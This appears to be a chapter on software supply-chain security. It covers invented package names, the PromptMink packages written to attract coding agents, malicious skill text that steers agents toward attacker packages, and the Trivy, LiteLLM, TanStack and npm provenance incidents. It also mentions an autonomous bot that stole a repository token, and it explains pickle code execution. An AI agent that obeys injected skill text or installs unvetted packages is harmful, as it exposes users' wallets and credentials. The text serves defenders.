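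Checking that a package name is registered gives little protection once someone has published a malicious package under a name the model invented. The check catches only unregistered names, which could not have been installed anyway. It is still useful because it keeps invented names out of a project's dependency list, where a later install would fetch whatever someone had since published under them.

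Detectors try to recognise suspicious packages that do exist. Hillah and colleagues added rules to flag packages that were less than 180 days old and had, for example, no named author or only one release. The rules raised ten flags that a plain registry check missed, all for two packages that the researchers did not claim were malicious. The models had not invented these packages, since the prompts named both. The detector gave each flag a probability of about 30 percent, which would send a package to a reviewer but not block it.

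In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) trained a classifier for use with models that run locally. Half of the 179 names their system flagged already existed on PyPI, and they describe these as squatted names or poor imitations of known projects. That description goes beyond the evidence, because a flag meant only that the package's name and registry data looked unusual. The classifier relied mostly on the number of maintainers and whether the package linked to GitHub, and an attacker can easily add a link.

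Other defences reduce the number of package names a model invents. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, adding real package names to the prompt cut the rate of invented Python packages from 24.7 to 11.5 percent, and asking the model to check its own answer cut it to 19.0 percent. Spracklen's team retrained models on examples without invented packages and lowered the rate by more than 80 percent, but the quality of the code fell noticeably.

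Constrained decoding goes further by preventing the model from writing a package name that is not on a list. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies it only when a model begins an install command. At each step, the model scores every possible next token, and PackMonitor rules out those that cannot lead to a permitted name. If the list contained only `requests` and `requests-cache`, a model that had written `requests-` could only continue with `cache`.

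With this restriction, five models produced no invented package names in two sets of tests. Each answer took 0.05 to 0.3 seconds longer, and the models did as well as before on a standard coding test. PyPI has more than 700,000 packages, so the researchers prepare the list once and reuse it.

With this method, an invented name can still appear in an import statement, and a developer may then install it by hand. A model steered away from an invented name may choose a real package that does the wrong thing. The method also requires control over how the model generates text, which teams that rent a model from a provider usually lack.

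Its guarantee also depends on the list. A fresh copy of PyPI includes the attacker's package as soon as the attacker registers it, so the model can write the name. A list that the company has reviewed does not have this problem. Installers can also enforce such a list by fetching packages only from an internal registry, whichever model suggested them.

### Packages written to attract agents

Attackers can try to get a model to choose their packages instead of waiting for the model to make a mistake. In *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, published by the security company ReversingLabs, Pezo (2026) describes a campaign called PromptMink, whose packages were real, had working functions and came with enthusiastic descriptions. Pezo attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea.

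The attackers published bait packages that offered useful functions for cryptocurrency projects. These contained no malicious code, but they depended on the attackers' other packages, which stole secrets. On 7 October 2025, npm removed one of the malicious packages. The attackers published the same code under a new name that day and then updated a bait package to use it. The bait package kept its reputation because it contained no harmful code to remove.

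In February 2026, a commit that listed Claude Opus as a co-author added one of the bait packages, `@solana-launchpad/sdk`, to a developer's project for an automated trading agent. The package brought in malware that could give the attackers access to users' crypto wallets. A month earlier, a bot on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, had posted that it used the same package because the package had a function it needed.

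Pezo infers from the descriptions and the number of packages that the attackers were aiming at coding agents. That is plausible, since an attacker can test a description before publishing it, using the models that developers use. The two cases only weakly support the further claim that the packages fooled agents more often than people, because a co-author line shows that Claude helped with the commit, but not whether Claude or the developer chose the package.

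Neither a registry check nor constrained decoding against a copy of npm would have stopped the install, because every package existed. A three-day cooldown would not have helped much either, because the replacement package first appeared in October 2025 and the attackers were still publishing malicious versions of it in late March 2026. A reviewer who scanned only the bait package would have found nothing, and would have had to examine its dependencies too.

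Instructions that an agent has loaded can also influence which package it chooses. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Me, Import This*, found that a malicious skill's text can bias an agent toward a package the attacker has chosen, even during ordinary coding tasks. A team can limit the effect by requiring an engineer to approve every new dependency, including transitive ones, before the agent installs it.

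## How build pipelines are compromised

A team that approves every package in its product can still run unreviewed code in the pipeline that builds it. Pipelines download their own tools, often have credentials that aren't stored on any laptop, and start without anyone watching. In March 2026, attackers took over the release process of the security scanner Trivy, used the scanner to steal LiteLLM's publishing credential, and published malicious releases of LiteLLM.

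### The parts of a pipeline

The four engineers keep their client library on GitHub. A file in the repository, called a workflow, defines the event that starts the pipeline and the steps that follow.

A workflow may start when someone changes the shared code, adds a version tag or opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that anyone with a GitHub account can submit to a public repository. Projects often test pull requests automatically, which means running strangers' code. GitHub's ordinary trigger, `pull_request`, is fairly safe because a workflow that starts from an outsider's copy of the repository gets no secrets and cannot change the project. Another trigger, `pull_request_target`, gives the workflow the project's secrets, and maintainers use it for chores such as labelling pull requests. If the same workflow also builds or tests the proposed code, that code runs with the project's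 privileges and can steal the secrets.

If a workflow inserts a pull request's title directly into a command, the runner may execute part of the title as code. PyPI advises projects to pass such text to commands through environment variables and to avoid `pull_request_target` altogether.

Many pipeline steps run programs by outside authors, which GitHub calls actions. An action's author, or anyone who steals the author's access, can change what it does. Engineers can limit this risk by pinning each action to a commit hash.

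Steps in the same job share a runner. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, notes in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that any step on GitHub's own Linux runners can gain administrator rights without a password. A malicious step can therefore read secrets from the runner's memory, even though GitHub hides them in the logs. Engineers can put steps in separate jobs and refer to a secret only in the job that uses it. Sharma (2026) found in *Trivy Compromised a Second Time* that when a workflow passes all its secrets to another workflow, only the secrets the second workflow refers to reach the runner's memory. Restricting the addresses a runner may connect to also makes it harder to send stolen data out.

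Pipelines often save downloaded packages and intermediate build files in a shared cache to speed up later runs. An outsider whose code runs in a minor job may be able to alter the cache, and a release job that restores it then runs the altered files. In December 2024, attackers poisoned the cache of Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision project, and its pipeline put a cryptocurrency miner into releases on PyPI. A release job that builds everything from scratch avoids this risk.

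Trusted publishing leaves no stored registry token for an outsider to copy. The publishing step still needs protection, because anyone who can add a version tag may be able to start a release. GitHub can require a named person to approve the step before it runs, and PyPI recommends this setting.

### Why a tag can move and a commit hash cannot

Git, the system that GitHub uses to store code, saves each state of a project as a commit. It identifies the commit by a hash computed from the files, the author, the dates, the message and the hash of the commit before it. If anyone changes a single character, the hash changes.

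A version tag such as `0.34.2` points to a commit, and anyone with write access to the repository can usually point it at a different one. A workflow that calls an action by its tag will then run the new code the next time it starts. The workflow file does not change, so a reviewer would see no sign of the switch there. In March 2025, attackers moved the tags of `tj-actions/changed-files`, an action used by thousands of projects, to code that copied secrets into build logs.

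### How Trivy lost control of its releases

Trivy checks software for known flaws. Many projects run it through an action called `trivy-action`, which uses another action, `setup-trivy`, to install Trivy.

On 28 February 2026, according to Sharma, an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw exploited a `pull_request_target` workflow in Trivy's repository and stole an access token. The token had permission to make the repository private and delete all its releases from 0.27.0 to 0.69.1. Aqua Security disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials.

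*Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), an advisory by Trivy's maintainers on GitHub, reports that they did not revoke all the old credentials at once and took a few days to replace them. An attacker with a token that still worked could have used it to read the new credentials. The maintainers present this as a possibility, and nobody has published proof of how the attacker kept access.

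It is also unclear whether one attacker was responsible throughout. Sharma writes as though the same attacker returned. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the bot stole the token and that TeamPCP, the group behind the later attacks, used the access that remained after the incomplete revocation. This matters little for defence, since a complete revocation would have prevented the later access in either case.

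On 19 March at about 17:43 UTC, the attacker moved 76 of the 77 version tags of `trivy-action` and all seven tags of `setup-trivy` to malicious commits. The attacker also used aqua-bot, an account that ran Trivy's release automation, to publish a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4. The release process distributed it to the usual download sites, package repositories and container registries.

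The altered `trivy-action` ran the malware before the real scan, so users still got the report they expected. According to Aqua Security, the attacker copied the author names, dates and messages of the original commits onto the replacements. But the replacements lacked GitHub's signature, and some were dated 2021 or 2022 although they followed a commit from March 2026. A person looking closely could have noticed these discrepancies, but a pipeline runs the action without checking for them.

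According to Aqua's timeline, the team had contained the attack by 20:38 that evening, but the advisory lists `trivy-action` as exposed until about 05:40 the next morning. On 22 March, the attacker used separately stolen credentials to publish two more malicious images, 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, on Docker Hub, where they stayed for about ten hours. According to Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026), people who pulled the image using the `latest` tag were also at risk.

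Somebody also deleted the thread where Aqua had disclosed the February theft and users were warning each other about the bad release. Sharma reports that when a user opened a new thread, at least 17 bot accounts filled it with bland praise within one second.

### Who was safe, and why

Workflows that called `trivy-action` by a recent commit hash kept running the old, safe code. Pinning had some gaps, though.

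Before 9 April 2025, `trivy-action` called another action, `setup-trivy`, by a tag. A workflow that pinned `trivy-action` to a commit from before that date therefore got the right version of `trivy-action` but could still get a malicious version of `setup-trivy`.

A hash also fixes a commit's contents but doesn't show who wrote it. GitHub stores a project's commits together with those of its forks, the copies that other people make, so a hash listed under a trusted project's name can lead to a stranger's commit, which researchers call an imposter commit. The attacker used one to build the malicious Trivy, replacing a reference to `actions/checkout`, GitHub's own action for fetching code, with the imposter commit's hash. The line would have looked like a properly pinned step to a reviewer.

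Update bots created the third gap. Sharma describes k8gb, an open-source project whose pipeline used Renovate to keep its pins current. Renovate proposed updating `trivy-action` to the hash of the malicious commit, and the pipeline ran it. A three-day cooldown on pipeline updates would have been longer than every exposure window in the advisory.

The attacker moved every `trivy-action` tag except 0.35.0. GitHub's advisory attributes this to immutable releases, a GitHub feature that fixes a release's tag and files. The maintainers enabled it on 4 March, before they published 0.35.0. Aqua gives the same explanation in one place, but elsewhere says the attacker had little reason to move the tag because it already pointed to the commit they were using as a base.

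GitHub also came to treat the attacker's moved tags as immutable, so the maintainers could not reuse the old names and had to publish replacements with a `v` in front. Aqua Security warns users not to rely on GitHub's "Immutable" badge, which appeared beside the poisoned tags.

Trivy's pipeline fetched the attacker's code during the build. The code never reached the main branch, so people who built Trivy from its public source were safe.

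### How the attackers reached LiteLLM

LiteLLM's pipeline also ran the Trivy scanner. Dholakia and Jaff name three causes of the compromise: all the steps shared one environment, that environment held static publishing credentials, and Trivy was not pinned, so the pipeline accepted whatever version was newest.

LiteLLM's pipeline ran on CircleCI, a separate service from GitHub Actions, so the attackers probably did not get in through the moved tags. SOCRadar reports that the pipeline installed Trivy through a system package manager, and the malicious version 0.69.4 was available that way for about three hours on 19 March. If the theft happened then, the attackers held LiteLLM's PyPI token for more than four days before they used it. On 20 March, Sharma was already telling affected projects to replace every credential their pipelines could reach. Replacing the token before the attackers used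 it would have stopped the upload.

Trend Micro argues that scanners are especially dangerous because they need broad access by design, including to environment variables and the runner's memory. But scanning files doesn't require a publishing credential, so a pipeline that exposes one to the scanner is partly to blame.

On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later and added a file that ran the malware whenever Python started.

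Accounts differ on how the malicious LiteLLM releases reached PyPI. The security company CloudSEK reported that the poisoned build published them, while LiteLLM says that the attacker bypassed the pipeline and uploaded them directly. CloudSEK told The Hacker News (2026) that the two accounts describe different stages of one attack. PyPI attributes the releases to a token exposed through Trivy, and LiteLLM found that nobody had added malicious code to its main branch. Both findings support a direct upload.

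LiteLLM paused releases and rebuilt its pipeline with separate environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing. It also adopted trusted publishing, and it released version 1.83.0 from the new pipeline on 30 March. However, a separate attack in October got a malicious release through the pipeline itself. GitGuardian (2026) traces that attack to a leaked key that LiteLLM had deleted but not revoked.

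The same campaign hit other organisations. The Hacker News reports that Checkmarx, a security company, lost control of GitHub repositories through credentials stolen in the Trivy attack, and that Mercor, a recruiting company, said it was affected by the malicious LiteLLM versions. The European Union's computer emergency team concluded with high confidence that attackers had entered a European Commission cloud account through Trivy and taken about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data.

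### Conflicting figures

LiteLLM says that the malicious versions were live for about 40 minutes, and PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure fits the download numbers and its own timeline better. PyPI received the first malware report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which is about 11:58 UTC if the count starts with the first release. If LiteLLM's figure were right, PyPI would have removed the packages by about 11:19, before anyone had reported them.

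LiteLLM's notice includes user-contributed scripts that by default search for pipeline jobs started between 08:00 and 12:44 UTC. According to PyPI's timeline, the packages stayed up until about 13:11, so the scripts could miss jobs from the last 27 minutes. LiteLLM's written advice to suspect any install up to 16:00 is safer.

Estimates of the number of exposed organisations differ. In August 2026, CloudSEK said more than 2,500. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) matched the stolen data to 2,488 company domains, and SOCRadar worked from 2,188 records. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) repeats CloudSEK's higher figure in its text. These estimates count organisations whose data appears in the stolen files, whether or not anyone used it. SOCRadar rates only 56 percent of its matches as high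 confidence. The counts also miss some victims, because many files contain working passwords but nothing that identifies their owner.

CloudSEK told The Hacker News that its figure of 434,000 counts captured files and thefts of data, not distinct pipelines. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* instead reports it as an estimate of exposed pipelines. Hudson Rock's count of 433,909 files is consistent with CloudSEK's explanation. Hudson Rock could attribute 118,829 dumps from runners to a company, an average of 48 per company, so a pipeline that ran many times probably produced many files.

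Most of these organisations did not lose their data through LiteLLM. SOCRadar found that 95 percent of its records (2,085 of 2,188) began before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared. The earliest record began at 18:05 on 19 March, about 20 minutes after the attacker moved Trivy's tags.

The records also show the limits of pinning actions. Of the 1,156 organisations whose pipeline service SOCRadar could identify, 496 used GitHub Actions and 660 used other services, such as GitLab and Jenkins. The moved tags would normally have had no effect on those other services, so the malicious scanner or its container image probably reached these 660 organisations directly. To avoid it, they needed to pin the scanner's version or the image's digest (a hash of the image's contents).

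### Where one change would have broken the chain

The four questions for trust paths give different answers at each link:

| Link | Who could change it? | When did it take effect? | Which credentials could it reach? | Who noticed? | A change that would have broken it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy's pull-request workflow, February | Anyone with a GitHub account | When the outsider's pull request started it | A token that controlled the repository | Trivy's team, after the takeover | Testing outsiders' code without secrets |
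| Trivy's replacement of credentials, March | Anyone who held a token that still worked | During the days it took | Possibly the new credentials | Apparently nobody until 19 March | Revoking every old credential at once |
| Trivy's tags and releases, 19 March | Whoever controlled aqua-bot | At a user's next pipeline run | Every secret on the user's runner | Maintainers and outside researchers, within hours | Pinning the action by hash and the scanner by version |
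| LiteLLM's security scan | Anyone able to publish Trivy | At the next scan | LiteLLM's publishing credentials | Apparently nobody until the malicious releases | Running the scan in a separate environment |
| Upload to PyPI, 24 March | Anyone who held the PyPI token | At a user's next unpinned install | Whatever the user's machine held | Users, who reported it to PyPI | Trusted publishing, with no token to steal |

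LiteLLM could not fix Trivy's workflow, but it could have made the last two changes and pinned the scanner. Pinning would have had little downside, because Trivy downloads its list of known flaws separately from the program, so an older version can still find new flaws. But pinning only helps until someone updates to a bad version. Running the scan in a separate environment protects the publishing credential no matter which tool is compromised or when.

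Trusted publishing depends on running the scan and the publishing step in separate jobs. If they had shared a job, a malicious scanner could have requested the short-lived identity itself and published a release immediately. The attackers would no longer have had days to use a stolen token, but they could still have reached LiteLLM's users.

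## What signing and provenance prove about a release

Projects that adopt trusted publishing often combine it with signatures and provenance attestations, so users can check where a file came from. In 2026, attackers still published malware through the pipelines of several such projects.

### How trusted publishing works

The four engineers set up trusted publishing for their client library once, in the package's settings on the registry. They enter the name of their GitHub repository and the name of the workflow file that publishes releases. Datadog Security Labs describes this entry as a policy that tells the registry who may publish what, and from where. Each release then follows the same steps:

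1. An engineer starts the workflow, and its publishing job requests an identity token from GitHub.
2. GitHub issues a signed token in a standard format called OpenID Connect (OIDC). It lists the repository, the workflow file, the branch or tag, and the event that started the run.
3. The job sends the token to the registry, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the contents with the engineers' entry.
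4. If they match, the registry returns a publishing credential that expires within minutes.
5. The job uploads the release.

The engineers still need to keep tests and scanners out of the publishing job, since any code there can request the identity token.

The registry also checks only the fields in its policy. According to SafeDep, npm matches the repository and workflow filename but not the branch. PyPI lets a project add to the policy the name of a GitHub environment, the setting that holds GitHub's approval rule.

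A project that adopts trusted publishing can still be vulnerable to stolen tokens. In December 2025, npm revoked its classic tokens, which could last indefinitely, and moved developers to login sessions of about two hours. According to The Hacker News' *npm's Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (2026), maintainers can still create 90-day tokens that skip the second login factor. Someone who steals one can publish a release without using the project's build pipeline.

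### Signing with Sigstore

In conventional signing, a project keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key, which users need to check each file's signature. The private key is one more secret to protect. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, removes the need to store it:

1. The signing tool creates a pair of keys in the runner's memory.
2. It sends the public key and the pipeline's identity token to Sigstore's certificate authority, which returns a certificate linking the key to that identity. The certificate is valid for ten minutes.
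3. The tool signs the file, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed.
4. The tool discards the private key.

Anyone who checks the file later can see which pipeline signed it, and the log shows that the signing happened while the certificate was valid. A project's maintainers can also search the log for signatures in its name that they didn't intend.

### What a provenance attestation contains

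A signature links a file to an identity. A provenance attestation adds an account of how the file came about. npm uses the format from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification by the Open Source Security Foundation, and its main fields are:

| Field | What it would contain for the team's library |
|---|---|
| Subject | The name of the released file and its hash |
| Source | The team's repository and the hash of the commit |
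| Workflow | The path of the workflow file, and the branch or tag |
| Builder | The service and type of runner that did the build |
| Run | A link to the record of that particular run |

SLSA also grades how hard it is to fake this information. Version 1.2 has four build levels:

| Build level | Requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | The project provides provenance | Mistakes, since a forger can easily write false provenance |
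| 2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the provenance | Changes to the file after the build |
| 3 | The service also stops runs from influencing one another and keeps signing keys away from the build's own steps | Tampering during the build |

An attestation doesn't prove which SLSA build level a release meets, so whoever verifies it has to decide which builders meet which requirements. SLSA version 1.2 grades source code separately from builds, and only the highest of its four source levels requires two people to agree on each change. A project can therefore reach the top build level without anyone reviewing its code.

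If the builder works as it should, a valid attestation proves that a particular pipeline built this exact file from a particular commit. It doesn't prove that the commit was free of malware or that whoever started or approved the run was who they appeared to be. It also can't rule out a poisoned cache unless the builder keeps other runs from writing to the caches it uses.

### Uploads that bypass the pipeline

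Provenance works best against an attacker who has stolen only a registry token. The March attackers had LiteLLM's PyPI token, and according to The Decoder, neither version they uploaded had a matching release on GitHub. They could not have obtained an attestation from LiteLLM's pipeline with that token alone, so a check for missing provenance would have flagged both versions.

That check would have been useful only if LiteLLM's genuine releases had provenance. Dholakia and Jaff explained afterwards that the company was only starting to move to trusted publishing, so those releases probably had none. In that case, a user who required provenance would have rejected every version of LiteLLM, including the genuine ones.

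A less strict rule rejects a release only if it has weaker evidence of origin than earlier releases of the same package. The JavaScript installer pnpm has a setting for this, `trustPolicy: no-downgrade`. The rule would not have helped LiteLLM's users in March, but it protects users of any package that has moved to trusted publishing and still accepts uploads by token.

### TanStack: valid provenance on malicious files

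TanStack makes open-source JavaScript libraries for web applications. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* reports that every maintainer used two-factor login and that the project had moved to trusted publishing so that there would be no long-lived token to steal. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, all with valid provenance. One of the packages, `@tanstack/react-router`, had about 12.7 million downloads a week.

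According to TanStack's post-mortem, which InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) summarises, the attackers combined three weaknesses:

1. A workflow with the `pull_request_target` trigger ran code from an outsider's pull request.
2. That code poisoned a build cache that the release workflow also used.
3. When the release workflow restored the cache, the malware extracted the pipeline's identity token from the runner.

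The malware then used the token to publish, and TanStack's own publishing step never ran. According to the post-mortem, as quoted by devtake, the malware broke the tests, and the workflow skips publishing when tests fail. The post-mortem lists this as luck, but the packages went out anyway, so the luck was that the failed tests made the attack easier to notice. Because the project's normal publishing step never ran, it can't have produced the attestations. The malware presumably obtained them itself by presenting the pipeline's identity to Sigstore.

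Borecraft (2026) describes the attestations as SLSA Build Level 3, which seems too high. Level 3 requires that one run cannot put false entries into a cache that another run uses, and the attack depended on doing this. If the malware also obtained its own attestations, the build steps could access the means of signing, which Level 3 also forbids. Anyone who took the provenance as proof that the files came from TanStack's source was therefore misled, although every signature was valid.

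An outside researcher noticed the attack within 20 minutes, according to AppSec Santa (2026). TanStack had no alerts and learned of it from a third party. The malicious files stayed available for hours, devtake reports, because npm does not let maintainers withdraw versions that other packages depend on. The attack affected only the repository for TanStack's Router and Start. Centraleyes' *The TanStack Breach and the Fragility of Trusted Code* lists Query, Table and AI among the unaffected libraries.

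The malware was a worm that soon reached companies building AI software. Borecraft, citing the security companies Aikido and Snyk, reports at least 169 affected packages and 373 malicious versions by 12 May. These included 65 packages from the automation company UiPath, Mistral AI's clients for npm and PyPI, and `guardrails-ai`, a Python library from Guardrails AI for checking language model output. LiteLLM reports more than 170 affected packages on npm and two on PyPI. The worm was still spreading, so the small difference may be because the counts were taken at different times.

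### Attackers who can change the source

Other attackers in 2026 took over an account that was allowed to change the project's code, which made the pipeline's cooperation easy to get.

On 1 June, an attacker published versions of more than 30 Red Hat npm packages that contained a worm. Proulx (2026), in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, explains that the attacker used a maintainer's account to push a fake release workflow to short-lived branches. The main branch had protection rules, but the attacker never touched it. npm accepted the releases because its policy allowed a workflow with the approved filename to publish from any branch. Nobody checked the attestations, which correctly recorded the short-lived branches.

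In August, an attacker took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a caching library with roughly 127 million downloads a week. The attacker pushed malicious code straight to the main branch and made a release from it. SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* reports that the worm reached more than 1,280 packages within hours. Every field in the first release's provenance would have looked normal, because the attacker used the real repository and workflow.

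An attack on 9 September hit `@dforge-core/dforge-mcp`, a package that provides an MCP server. The attacker could already push to the main branch, though it is unclear how. According to CloudSEK's findings, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026), the attacker changed three lines so that any push to the main branch started the release workflow, and 14 minutes later rewrote the workflow so that it could publish unattended. The malicious version remained the latest for about 36 minutes. Its malicious code ran when someone launched the server, not when they installed the package.

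CloudSEK notes that this release would have passed `npm audit signatures`, npm's command for checking signatures and attestations. The command can confirm that an attestation is genuine, but not that the maintainer wrote the commit. CloudSEK writes that provenance attests "where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest". The record was still useful afterwards because Sigstore's log identifies the attacker's commit.

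### LiteLLM in October: signatures and approvals from stolen accounts

LiteLLM had rebuilt its release process after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that by October releases ran from a private repository with trusted publishing, the company signed its container images, and nobody could move an image's version tag. An engineer had to start each release, which also needed approval from an account locked to a laptop in the office.

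On 21 October, the pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. The company's first explanation was that an attacker had probably entered an internal system through a recently patched flaw and found GitHub tokens in its logs. Two days later Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, replaced that account with a different one:

1. On 27 May, a configuration file in one of LiteLLM's public repositories exposed the master key to an internal platform for running agents. The team overwrote the commit and listed the key for revocation, but never revoked it.
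2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and took a GitHub token that belonged to an owner of the whole organisation.
3. With that token, the attacker ran workflows in internal repositories to collect more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights.
4. The attacker proposed a change to the release repository and could not get it approved, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and push it.
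5. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

The change in step 4 made the release workflow fetch its source from `Berri-AI/litellm` instead of `BerriAI/litellm`. The attacker controlled the lookalike.

The rule about the office laptop was not in force that day because LiteLLM had relaxed it earlier in the week to ship fixes faster. Any two engineers could start and approve a release. Jensen and Wang believe that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token, and that the attacker used two accounts to avoid drawing attention in the audit logs. GitHub treats a token from its command-line tool as having passed two-factor login, so it did not require a second factor before sensitive changes.

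Requiring two people to approve a release protects it only if a stolen token isn't enough to give approval. Here one attacker held both tokens. Requiring a physical device would have protected the release better, but only if the organisation's owner needed more than a token to remove that requirement.

LiteLLM had signed every container image with the same stored key. Its instructions for users, reproduced in NewReleases' *Verify Docker Image Signature*, are to check the signature against the project's public key. The malicious images came from the real pipeline, which could use the signing key, so this check could not distinguish them from good ones.

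Help Net Security reports that the build record for the container image listed the lookalike repository as its source. A program that compared the source with the exact name `BerriAI/litellm` would have rejected the image because of the extra hyphen, though a person might well have missed it.

PyPI users may not have had the same clue. The attestation projects usually publish on PyPI links a file's hash to the pipeline that uploaded it, but doesn't have to include the source code's origin. For LiteLLM, that pipeline was in the company's own release repository. Comparing the package's files with the public source would still have exposed the attack, because the official source for 1.107.0 contained no malware.

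LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and has signed releases without a stored key since 15 November, which leaves one less secret to steal. Signing without a stored key would not have stopped the October release by itself, because the attacker ran the genuine workflow and would have received a genuine certificate. Researchers have not established a link between the October attack and the one in March, according to Ankura (2026).

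### The abandoned repository names on npm

The attackers who hit TanStack, Red Hat and LiteLLM needed an account or a way into the pipeline. In October, Bloom Security described a flaw in npm's trusted publishing that required neither (Help Net Security, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, 2026).

npm recorded a trusted repository by its name, such as `owner/repo`. GitHub also gives each repository and each owner a permanent number, and includes both numbers in the identity token, but npm did not check them. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted a repository without updating the entry on npm, the old name could become available. A stranger could then:

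1. create a repository under the old name,
2. add a workflow file with the filename that npm expected, and
3. run it and receive a credential to publish the maintainer's package.

Bloom tested the whole attack on its own package. The resulting release had a valid attestation for the repository that had claimed the old name.

Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined downloads a month. The average package had fewer than 1,000, so most were small. GitHub already retires some popular names when an owner's account disappears or is renamed, and Bloom reports counting only names that a stranger could claim. Nobody knows whether anyone exploited the flaw.

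Bloom reported the problem on 6 June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. An entry that no release has used now expires after 48 hours, and the first successful release ties the entry to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub has not made clear whether the fix also covers entries that releases used before the change. Maintainers can list their entries with `npm trust list` and remove any that point to a repository they no longer control.

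### Did provenance fail?

The incidents differ in whether the record contained anything a user could have caught:

| Incident | What the attacker had | What was unusual in the record |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | A PyPI token | No provenance, though earlier releases probably had none either |
| TanStack, May | Code inside the release run | Apparently nothing |
| Red Hat, June | A maintainer's account | The branch |
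| keyv, August | A maintainer's account | Apparently nothing |
| dforge-mcp, September | Permission to push to the main branch | Probably the event that started the run |
| LiteLLM, October | Tokens of an owner and two engineers | The source repository of the container image |
| npm name flaw (a test by Bloom) | An abandoned repository name | The repository's permanent number |

SC Media's commentary on keyv argues that the industry adopted a control that verifies custody and began treating it as if it verified intent. That fairly describes keyv, where the attestation was accurate but the code was malicious. A build record cannot show that an attacker controls a maintainer's account.

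It fits the other incidents less well. In the Red Hat and October LiteLLM attacks, the record contained the information users needed, but the usual checks didn't cover it. Better checks would have stopped those releases. TanStack is the only case where the provenance itself was at fault. Its value depends on the builder keeping runs apart, and GitHub's shared cache let one run alter another. TanStack could have avoided this by building releases without a cache.

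Provenance also helps investigators, because an attacker who has to go through the pipeline leaves a commit, a run or a log entry. This is partly why Jensen and Wang could describe the October attack in detail, even though the attacker had deleted some workflow records.

### What a verification policy must specify

A check that an attestation is valid answers only whether some pipeline produced the file. To learn whether it was the right one, the team needs to write down in advance what it expects for each package. For the gateway, a useful policy would specify:

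- whether a release without provenance is acceptable;
- the exact name of the source repository and, where the attestation includes it, its permanent number;
- the workflow file allowed to publish;
- the branch or tag that releases come from, and the event that normally starts them;
- the builders the team accepts.

The engineers can take the expected values from the project's documentation, or from several older releases that have been public for months. They should not take them from the release under inspection, because an attacker can write anything in a package's description and links. A policy copied from older releases would still accept releases from an attacker who had controlled the project all along, but in every incident in the table the project had a history of good releases.

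The permanent number matters because someone else can take over a repository's name. If the engineers' policy had listed only the old name of a repository that its maintainer had since abandoned, it would have accepted a release made through the npm flaw. Sigstore's certificates include the number, so a program can check it without contacting GitHub.

Such a policy takes work to maintain. Projects rename repositories and rewrite workflows for good reasons, and LiteLLM replaced its entire pipeline within a week of the March attack. Each change would block the next release until an engineer confirmed it. This work is worthwhile for a gateway that holds every model key, but probably not for hundreds of transitive dependencies. For those, the team can reject releases whose evidence of origin has become weaker and rely on a cooldown for the rest. A three-day wait would have protected against the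 TanStack and dforge-mcp releases, which looked ordinary on npm but were caught by researchers or maintainers within an hour.

The installer has to apply the policy automatically, especially where coding agents install packages. Bloom estimates from its customers' data that agents on a developer's machine install close to 350 packages a month, not counting dependencies, and that usually no one reviews the package or its maintainer.

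## What runs when a model is loaded from a registry

The four engineers can control their gateway with a lock file and a written policy because it is installed as a package. But a line of Python in the assistant downloads their open model, which sorts customers' questions by subject, from Hugging Face. No package installer checks the model's files, some of which may contain code.

### From a name to a working model

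Hugging Face gives each model a two-part name, `Author/ModelName`, and stores it as a Git repository, as GitHub does with source code. The engineers put the name in a call to Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library, which then does the following:

1. It looks up the name and picks the newest version unless the engineers ask for another.
2. It downloads the configuration, the weights and the files for the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. It keeps copies in a cache on the machine.
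3. It builds an empty network from the configuration. Some models need Python code from the repository for this, and the library runs that code if the engineers have allowed it.
4. It reads the weights file and copies the numbers into the network.

The engineers see a single function call. If an attacker controls the model's page, the attacker's code may run in step 3 or step 4 with all the privileges of the program that loads the model.

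### Why reading a pickle file can run code

PyTorch users have long saved their models with pickle, Python's built-in method for writing objects to a file. A pickle file contains a list of instructions for rebuilding the object. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes pickle's file reader as a small virtual machine. It executes the instructions in order, keeps intermediate results on a stack, and returns the top item when it reaches the stop instruction.

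Most of the instructions do routine work such as creating a list. Others can affect the rest of the machine:

- An import instruction fetches a function or class from a Python module.
- An invocation calls that function with arguments from the file.
- An alteration changes an existing object, which may lie outside the model.

Some model files contain instructions that run during loading to rebuild the model's layers. An attacker can add instructions that import a function for running operating-system commands and call it. The command runs while the file loads, even if the victim never uses the model.

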